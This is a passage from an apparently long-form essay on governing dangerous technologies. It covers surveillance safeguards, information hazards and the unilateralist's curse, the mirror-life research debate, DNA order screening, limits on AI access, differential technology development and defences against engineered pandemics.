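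Bostrom replies that a careful project started in calm times might make tyranny less likely by replacing a worse one that a government would otherwise build in a panic. This argument has some merit, since the US Congress took only about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 to pass the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. But the careful system's safeguards would have to survive the crisis. A frightened government might take over the system and remove them, and it would then have a working network much sooner than if it had started from nothing. Bostrom adds that protection against Type-1 threats might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism, but whether it is depends on the same unknown probabilities as before.

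Keeping the system off would also make it less reliable. Engineers would need recordings of ordinary life to measure how often the software raises false alarms, and officers would need practice in responding. A standby system that could be ready within hours would therefore have to monitor at least some people all the time.

One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can turn the system on. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified request and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. If all five must agree, an abusive request succeeds once in 100,000 times, but a justified one succeeds only 59 per cent of the time. If three are enough, an abusive request succeeds about 0.9 per cent of the time and a justified one about 99 per cent. The rule works well as long as the five are independent, but a ruler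 who can replace their members controls all of them.

### Systems that reveal less

This kind of shared control is part of a broader approach called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as controlling who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

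Information is usually much harder to control. Anyone who receives it can copy it and use it for something else. It also tends to come in bundles, so that a person who shows a driving licence to prove their age reveals everything else on the card too. A trusted supervisor could look at the information on everyone's behalf, but then somebody has to supervise the supervisor. Trask and colleagues break the task of solving these problems into five parts, which would apply to Bostrom's freedom tags roughly as follows:

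- Input privacy: computers analyse the recordings without anyone being able to see them.
- Output privacy: an officer who receives an alarm can't use it to work out other facts about the wearer.
- Input verification: the officer can confirm that the recording is genuine and came from the right tag.
- Output verification: outsiders can check that the software searched only for what the law allows.
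- Flow governance: no one can change the rules without the consent of everyone who is entitled to a say.

Cryptographers have invented tools for some of this. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation lets several organizations calculate a joint result without sharing their data. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, and multi-party computation requires the participants to exchange a great many messages. Analysing every person's video with these tools would probably cost far more than 1.6 cents an hour. Answering narrow questions, such as whether a customer is on a list of banned buyers, is much more practical.

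A system like this would miss any threat it wasn't designed to detect. A dog trained to smell explosives won't notice a vial of virus, and a truly new black ball would probably not match any existing category. Encryption would not reduce false alarms either. The software would still flag 8 million innocent people, and somebody would have to look at their recordings to clear them. The framework of Trask and colleagues also covers only how to enforce rules, so people would still have to agree on the rules.

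Nielsen proposes a more ambitious aim, "provably beneficial surveillance". It would have to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this to making AI provably safe, because provable AI safety works only if everyone who builds a powerful AI has good intentions.

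He is surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about an average citizen. He is also encouraged that designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements to surveillance, since most systems have had little outside oversight, decentralization or competition.

The comparison with Apple is limited because Apple is subject to courts, has competitors and can lose customers to other phone makers, while a compulsory worldwide system might face none of these constraints. Nielsen says that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which makes it harder to see where competition would come from. He also says the design would take extensive work that he has not done, so provably beneficial surveillance is a research goal and cannot yet be adopted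 as a policy.

### Watching a few laboratories and suppliers

Governments can already monitor the places where a dangerous discovery seems most likely. Besides background checks and tracking materials, Bostrom suggests monitoring scientists while they are in certain laboratories and making it easier for staff to report a colleague. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking the users of AI systems are similarly targeted. None of these measures affects most people or records most of private life.

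They also make false alarms easier to handle. A supplier that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a million orders has a thousand cases to review, and it can usually resolve each one by asking the customer what the order is for. The delay inconveniences an honest researcher, but it is much less serious than a visit from the police.

This kind of monitoring works only when an attacker has to pass through a watched place. It would miss someone using common materials at home, the case that led Bostrom to the Panopticon. It can also fail inside the laboratory. If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a trusted scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute. American institutions have since had to assess the suitability of staff who handle dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies also vet them. Bostrom finds two remaining weaknesses. Without global coordination, someone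 with bad intentions can look for a country with looser rules. The controls also still focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the greater worry.

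## Restricting research, materials and access

With surveillance, governments leave a dangerous technology in place and try to catch the people who would misuse it. They can also try to stop anyone from developing the technology, or limit who can get it. The most sweeping restriction would be to halt all technological progress.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development. Because he counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, a complete halt would mean ending nearly all inventive activity worldwide. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation.

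Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Enrichment plants now raise that share with large numbers of centrifuges. Lasers might do this in a smaller building with less electricity, which would make a secret plant easier to hide. Bostrom argues that the benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power could hardly make up for this risk, and that the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

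Governments have not taken this advice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a laser enrichment plant in 2012, although the American Physical Society had asked it to assess proliferation risk as part of licensing. Nobody built that plant, but Global Laser Enrichment now plans one in Kentucky. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, so its government values a domestic supply, which gives it a stronger reason to allow laser enrichment than the small saving in Bostrom's comparison.

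A government can restrict a technology only if there is something it can withhold. This could be a scarce material like plutonium, a machine or service that only a few suppliers sell, or a fact that others would find hard to discover for themselves.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge secret

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom distinguished several kinds in a 2011 paper. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, may help someone who already has a plan. A general idea can be dangerous without any details, and so can drawing attention to it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

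Physicists tried to keep a secret of this kind before the Second World War. In 1939 Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish measurements suggesting that a chain reaction was possible, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Szilard had more success the next year with a narrower secret, when Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a discouraging result with graphite and relied on heavy water, which was much harder to obtain, so Fermi's silence may have slowed them.

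Withholding research from publication can also reveal that it is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Joliot-Curie's decision illustrates a problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several groups know the same secret and any of them can publish it, each judges for itself whether publication would do more good than harm, and some will be too optimistic. The most optimistic group then decides for everyone, even if all the groups mean well and most judge correctly.

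If each of 20 groups independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

With five groups, the chance that at least one publishes would be 23 per cent. For that chance to be only 5 per cent with 20 groups, each group's chance of publishing would have to be about 1 in 390. Real groups read the same papers and talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true figure for 20 groups may be lower than 64 per cent.

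Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for example by taking a vote. They also suggest that a scientist who is about to act alone should ask why nobody else has done so. In the example, the chance of publication would fall from 64 to about 8 per cent if any three groups had to agree. If all 20 had to agree, the most pessimistic group would decide, and harmless or useful results would stay hidden.

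A voting rule binds only those who accept it. Bostrom imagines an opponent of a research ban who publishes the secret discovery to show that the ban doesn't work. Bostrom considers censorship a temporary measure at best, since other scientists may make the same discovery.

Secrecy also hinders defenders, who often need the same information as attackers. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked two research groups to leave details out of papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. The following March it reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing them, partly because the results could help countries that monitor bird flu recognize dangerous changes in the wild.

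Software researchers have a partial solution. They tell the manufacturer about a flaw and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, by which time a fix should be ready. A vaccine usually takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update, so biologists would have to keep the secret for longer and share it with more people. Every additional defender who learns it increases the chance of a leak.

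### Asilomar

Restricting research in advance can prevent dangerous discoveries that would otherwise have to be kept secret. The best-known attempt began in 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Berg's group did not know whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous.

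In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments were to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear.

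The pause held partly because it was short and few laboratories could do the work. Most of them also depended on public money, which gave the later guidelines some force. But the organizers had left biological warfare off the agenda, and an agreement among academics did not stop the secret Soviet weapons programme from taking up genetic engineering.

### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar choice about mirror organisms, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things are "handed", meaning they could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of every handed molecule.

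In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a warning by 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect or fight a mirror bacterium. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to eat it. The scientists could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that drugs or resistant crops would be enough, because nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world.

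Scientists could foresee the danger because they already knew roughly what making a mirror organism would involve. Evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so mirror life could only come from a laboratory. Researchers would probably have to learn to build a living bacterium from non-living parts and then make mirror versions of those parts. Adamala and colleagues thought this was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances, which left time to warn people.

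The cost of making mirror bacteria also made it safer to publish the warning, because a reader who wants to make them still can't. Explaining the danger did draw attention to the idea, but it gave little away, unlike in Bostrom's story about Szilard.

Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up their own project. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included recipients of a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to make such cells. Scientists rarely ask for a ban on their own work, so the warning is harder to dismiss as the anxiety of outsiders.

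Unlike Asilomar's recommendations, those of Adamala and colleagues would forbid research that aims to create the organism in question, a mirror bacterium. They would also prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Asilomar relied partly on weakened bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues reject that approach for mirror life because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards, and other people could later make versions without them. They also think a ban would sacrifice few benefits. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce those without a living organism. They therefore want no restrictions on mirror molecules for such uses, and want most research on synthetic cells to continue.

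### Disagreement about mirror life, and decisions so far

The evidence of danger is indirect. Asimov Press points out that the 300-page technical report behind the warning uses words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. Adamala and colleagues reply that many environments, possibly including the bodies of animals, contain enough nutrients that have no handedness. Experiments with mirror molecules can test parts of this argument, but a complete test would require making a mirror organism, which Adamala and colleagues oppose.

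People also disagree about where research should stop. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A line that early may block useful chemistry, but a later one would leave only a few steps between permitted research and a mirror organism. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva foundation, argued at a meeting for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

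Most decisions since the warning have concerned funding and advice. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, while the UK's main research funder simply added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief in March 2026, according to the United Nations. The brief describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules as low, as quoted by UNU, the UN's university.

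The strongest measure so far is a United States Government (2026) policy, issued on 20 July 2026, that ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This research makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and, according to a footnote, includes creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't ban privately funded research, which a government working group is still considering. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported that as of September 2026 no government had banned mirror life by law and that scientists were divided over a ban at this stage.

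A funding rule in one country leaves room for the unilateralist's curse, in which one group goes ahead with something that most others consider too dangerous. According to a RAND report summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, some scientists may go ahead with creating mirror life because they reject the warning or believe they can control the risk. The report argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, since containment may be impossible afterwards. It recommends openness, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and early engagement with China in particular. The American policy bars federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu says include China. It doesn't prohibit international collaboration, but the funding ban may make the cooperation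 that RAND recommends harder to arrange.

Mirror life is relatively easy to restrict because scientists saw the danger early, the work is expensive, and mirror organisms offer few benefits. A discovery that lacked any of these features would be harder to restrict, and a recipe for ruin would by definition be cheap to carry out.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

When a technology is too useful for scientists to give up, governments can restrict the materials used with it. A supplier of synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. It can also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. If something looks wrong, it asks questions or refuses the sale.

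Screening works well only if attackers can't get around it by going to another supplier. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members have agreed to screen, says they account for roughly 80 per cent of the world's capacity. Screening could still stop far fewer than 80 per cent of attackers, because they can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

Other gaps are that a database may miss a danger nobody has listed and that laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on the premises. Bostrom would prefer to have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service rather than let anyone own a machine.

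The rules depend heavily on where the supplier and customer are:

- United States: Suppliers have had voluntary federal guidance since 2010. A 2024 framework went further and told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed.
- United Kingdom: The government published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. It is voluntary.
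- European Union: In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers as part of a European Biotech Act. Proposals of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

A rule that covers only publicly funded buyers gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because those that don't would lose these customers. Private buyers can still order from a company that doesn't screen and is willing to lose that business. A legal duty on every supplier would close that gap within one country, but not abroad.

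Such physical checks may become more important because designing an organism on a computer is much harder to restrict. The United States Government explicitly left most purely computational research out of its July 2026 ban, including the use of models to design new biological agents. Its rules apply once somebody proposes to make the result, which for most designs would require DNA.

### Limiting access to AI

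AI is easiest to restrict while powerful systems need enormous computing power. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives three reasons. Few companies can afford to train the leading models, so regulators have few to watch. The computing power used to train a model gives some advance indication of what it will be able to do. Data centres are hard to hide, and their specialized chips come from very few suppliers.

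Kembery expects these advantages to shrink as researchers find more efficient methods. He cites a projection that the cost of training a model with a given level of ability will fall about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $100,000. Regulators could still find the most powerful systems by looking for the largest data centres, but they would miss cheaper models that match older ones and might already be dangerous.

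Companies can also control who uses a model they have already built. If they run it on their own computers, they can filter requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. They can also reserve help with sensitive work, such as virology, for people who prove who they are and where they work. Anthropic does something similar by offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users.

Such checks can confirm a person's name and employer, but not their intentions, so they would not stop a malicious insider. They are much better at excluding the unskilled loners who worry Amodei, because few of them work for a recognized laboratory.

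All these controls end when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and the company can't recall it. The same is true if somebody steals the weights, so limits on access also depend on good computer security.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If that gap holds, a capability that a company restricted to vetted users in January could be available to everyone by May. By comparison, the American policy on dangerous biology gave government agencies 180 days just to write guidance.

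Suppose, for illustration, that free access to a certain capability would cause an average of one attack every ten years. Restricting access for four months would then prevent about 0.03 attacks on average. Restricting each new generation of models doesn't make the delay accumulate, because every capability still arrives only four months late. The delay helps much more if somebody uses it to prepare a defence.

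The average lag of open models behind closed ones could understate or overstate the value of restricting closed models. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of an open model's training data, and the model might then trail further behind on weapons than on general tests. But an attacker may not need the best model, and if last year's open models already give enough help, restricting this year's closed ones achieves little.

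Barnett and Scher conclude in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that limits on individual products are not enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to lead to human extinction by default. They think that if governments do little, companies will probably release highly capable open models, which would drastically increase the danger from malicious users. They propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. It would rely largely on monitoring specialized chips, and the halt could last decades.

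This would last longer than a four-month lag, but only if every country with large data centres took part. It would also become harder to enforce each year if Kembery is right about falling costs. A long halt might therefore have to cover research on more efficient methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips.

### Lost research and concentrated power

Restrictions can stop valuable work as well as dangerous work. The American policy of July 2026 does not define its categories very precisely. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said in the article on Huxiu that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The government had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of which concerned tuberculosis, a disease that spreads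 slowly and is treatable.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a similar objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the policy to impede the response to future outbreaks. The society would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. That could reduce accidents, but it would not help if the knowledge were the danger. Adamala and colleagues also don't trust even the most secure laboratories with mirror bacteria.

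The losses from restricting research are hard to measure because nobody can count the discoveries that scientists didn't make. Adamala and Glass, who want to stop work on mirror life, say that many breakthroughs in their field were unforeseen and depended on scientists being free to work. This is a good reason to prefer bans on specific goals, such as making a mirror bacterium, to bans on methods with many uses.

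Restrictions also give power to whoever grants access. If only a few companies could make DNA, they could charge more and would learn a good deal about every customer's research. If AI companies decide who counts as a legitimate biologist, a large American university will probably qualify more easily than a small clinic in a poor country. Open-weight models avoid this dependence on AI companies. They can also run on a user's own computer, so no company sees what the user asks.

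The same problem is more serious when governments hold the power. Barnett and Scher compare several ways of governing AI and judge that a single project run by the US government would have a low risk of misuse by outsiders but high risks of war and of "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They rate the lock-in risk as medium even for the worldwide halt they favour. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the medium rating is more credible because Barnett and Scher had every reason to present the halt in a good light.

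Rules that officials can relax do less damage if the original fear was mistaken, as the rules after Asilomar showed. Adamala and colleagues would lift their proposed ban if compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. The American policy requires its new review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations, so outsiders will be able to see some of what it blocks. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so a company unsure whether its model is dangerous has a reason to wait, even if only for a few months.

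## Developing defences first

Restrictions on research and on AI models can give people time to prepare defences. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom turned this idea into a general policy. He thought governments could rarely prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because bans get broken, and a single violation could be fatal if the technology copies itself. But governments could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps which ones are developed first.

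Bostrom called this "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Nielsen (2024) notes that the idea is older than the name. In biology, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless a responsible country makes it first.

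### Why the order of inventions matters

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", the idea that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give them. If this is true, a ban can only delay a dangerous invention, but the order in which inventions arrive could still matter greatly. For example, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

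Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and an effective defence in fifteen, with a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack in each year in between. The chance of catastrophe is then about 41 per cent. If the defence arrives three years earlier, or the weapon three years later, the chance falls to 19 per cent. If the defence arrives first, the chance is close to zero, even though both still arrive.

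Bostrom adds that society may be getting better at handling dangerous inventions, which would be a reason to delay the worst of them even if no specific defence is in sight. Even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to happen after they and their families had lived out their lives.

Speeding up all research might also help. If research went twice as fast, the five-year gap in the example would shrink to two and a half years and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 23 per cent. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002 for developing superintelligence early, since it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of self-copying machines and a defence against them. This works only if research takes up most of the gap. If the five years consist of one year of research and four years of manufacturing the defence and getting people to use it, doubling the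 speed of research shortens the gap by only six months and leaves the chance of catastrophe at about 38 per cent.

Anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies are developed also needs some idea of which ones will be dangerous. Experts have often guessed wrong. When somebody asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

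Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell just from the energy involved that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one. A black ball that came as a complete surprise would meet none of these conditions. Societies could still prepare for some surprises, because a defence such as an air filter works against many different germs, including ones nobody has thought of.

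### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The examples in the table come from Sandberg, a co-author.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-increasing | Makes a catastrophe more likely or more harmful | Techniques that make a dangerous virus spread more easily |
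| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code |
| Defensive | Leaves the risky technology as it is but reduces the harm | A vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Refrigerants that don't destroy the ozone layer |

Inventing a safety technology does not ensure that people will use it properly. The United States began to introduce nuclear locks in the 1960s, for example, but many officers resented them, and Sandberg cites a claim that the military may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

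The clearest success Sandberg cites is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the codes that now protect bank accounts and private messages, so cryptographers have designed replacements before anyone has built such a computer. The US government published its first standards for them in 2024. This case is close to ideal because the threat is known and the new codes deal with it directly. Even so, a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists, so organizations have to switch years in advance.

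Speeding up a defence has a big advantage over banning a weapon, because a single funder may be enough to develop the defence, while a ban fails if a single group ignores it. If each of 20 foundations and agencies independently has a 10 per cent chance of funding a promising project, the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent. Scientists also welcome new money more readily than new prohibitions. But one funder usually can't put the result in every home and hospital, and Sandberg warns that opposition returns when the money must come from somebody else's budget.

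### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant he calls "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin wants people to build technology quickly but to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack. His examples include clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge whether information is true.

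Bostrom's principle doesn't cover who should control the protective technology. In 2002 he even listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks. Buterin worries about a powerful protector as much as about attackers, so he prefers defences that people can own and use themselves. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally. Technology that gave everyone similar protection would make them less dependent on a ruler for safety.

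Decentralized defence avoids much of the danger of a lasting tyranny, but it leaves out some useful defences. A household can buy a respirator, but it can't monitor a city's sewage for new viruses or decide which orders a DNA company should refuse. Buterin has also accepted that decentralized defence may not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered that if weaker measures such as legal liability were not enough, the computing power available for AI worldwide might be cut by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, which would require a good deal of central control.

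Nielsen thinks all such plans also concentrate power in another way. If the answer to dangerous technology is always more technology, the people who understand and build it gain power and everyone else loses it. Decentralized tools reduce this problem but don't remove it, because most people who own a water filter or an encrypted phone have to trust its designers.

### What it costs to attack and to defend

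The offence–defence balance compares the cost of causing a harm with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. If an attacker can do $1 million of damage for $1,000, and preventing that damage costs $100,000, the balance favours the attacker by 100 to 1. Defence may still be worth buying, because it costs less than the damage, but a defender who faces many such attackers could run out of money.

The balance between attack and defence can change even when both sides increase their investment in proportion. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled invasions and cyberattacks mathematically and found that in both cases growing investment at first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. When two small armies face each other along a long border, the invader can pass through gaps in the defender's line. If both armies keep growing in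 proportion, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

A simplified version of the software case shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p. Defenders repair every flaw they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't is then:

100 × p × (1 − p)

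| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 25 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 9 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | about 10 per cent |

AI that searches for flaws could therefore make software less secure for a while before making it much more secure. The last column is less encouraging than the middle one because, if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, defenders gain little until they have found nearly every flaw. But developers can search a program before releasing it, which gives defenders an advantage that the table leaves out.

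Software is unusually well suited to defence. Engineers can write a fix once, copy it for almost nothing and distribute it worldwide in hours, and the fix permanently removes the flaw from every computer on which it is installed. Even here, defence often fails in practice. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack shut down computers in British hospitals through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, because many organizations had not installed it.

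There is no reason to assume that the pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe found for software also holds for vaccines. The human immune system can't be sent an update as software can. Scientists have to develop a vaccine for the particular disease, test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Vaccination also doesn't remove a fixed list of weaknesses, because a different virus, or a new variant of the same one, may get past it.

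Suppose an attacker can make a new virus for $100,000, which is what it cost to recreate horsepox, and a new vaccine costs $10 billion to develop, produce and distribute. (The vaccine price is invented, as is the respirator price below.) The defender would then spend 100,000 times as much as the attacker, and a hundred attackers could force the world to spend $1 trillion. Reusable respirators at $25 each would cost $205 billion for all 8.2 billion people and would work against every airborne virus the attackers made, so the number of attackers would not affect the total very much.

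If the respirators lasted ten years, they would cost about $20 billion a year. If they halved the damage from a pandemic that would otherwise cost $10 trillion, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance of such a pandemic was more than 0.4 per cent a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024, and the 1918 influenza was much deadlier. Two such pandemics in about a century suggest a rate of around 2 per cent a year, even without attackers. A government could therefore justify this defence without deciding whether the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

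### Defences against engineered pandemics

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a programme of this kind in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). Delay means slowing the spread of the ability to cause a pandemic, for instance by screening DNA orders. Detect means noticing any new disease early, including one nobody has listed as a threat. Defend means protecting people well enough to keep food, water, power and policing going during an outbreak.

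Esvelt puts less weight on vaccines because a disease may spread faster than anyone can make them. As the omicron variant of the coronavirus spread, the share of Americans with antibodies from a past infection rose from about 34 to 58 per cent between December 2021 and February 2022, according to blood surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

#### Early detection

Most sewage monitoring tests for a short list of known germs. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can look for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project Esvelt helped start, does this with sewage, and the US government collects samples from international air travellers and aircraft waste.

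If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak when it has reached one person in 10,000 rather than one in 100 gains about 20 days. That is enough time to distribute stockpiled equipment, but not to build a factory. Early detection matters even more for a disease that spreads without noticeable symptoms. HIV had been circulating for decades before American doctors noticed an unusual cluster of illnesses in 1981.

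#### Protective equipment

Reusable respirators with replaceable filters already exist, and the best filters stop more than 99.9 per cent of test particles. The obstacles are fit, comfort and supply. In March 2020 American officials said the country had about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks its medical workers might need in a severe pandemic. Countries bought many more during Covid-19, but masks expire, and governments tend to lose interest in stockpiles once an emergency ends.

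#### Air cleaning

Better ventilation and filters can remove germs from indoor air, and ultraviolet light can kill them. A type called far-UVC is promising because it kills microbes but hardly penetrates skin or eyes, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues reported that such lamps reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by more than 98 per cent. There is much less evidence on whether the lamps reduce illness, which the experiment did not measure. The lamps can also produce ozone, a pollutant.

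None of these measures has to be perfect. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and 70 per cent of infections spread through indoor air. If cleaning that air prevented nine in ten of those infections, each person would infect about 1.1 others, and the outbreak would still grow, though slowly. If respirators prevented a fifth of the remaining infections, the figure would fall to about 0.9 and the outbreak would die out.

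Far-UVC lamps are still expensive, but government purchases might bring the price down. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. If lamp prices fell at the same rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in the number shipped, would make the lamps almost 90 per cent cheaper. An increase that large is plausible only because so few buildings have the lamps now.

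#### Faster vaccines

The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Designing a vaccine took only days, while testing and manufacturing took most of the year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to reduce the total to 100 days by developing prototype vaccines for families of viruses in advance. In August 2025, however, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design.

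#### A world immune to biological catastrophe

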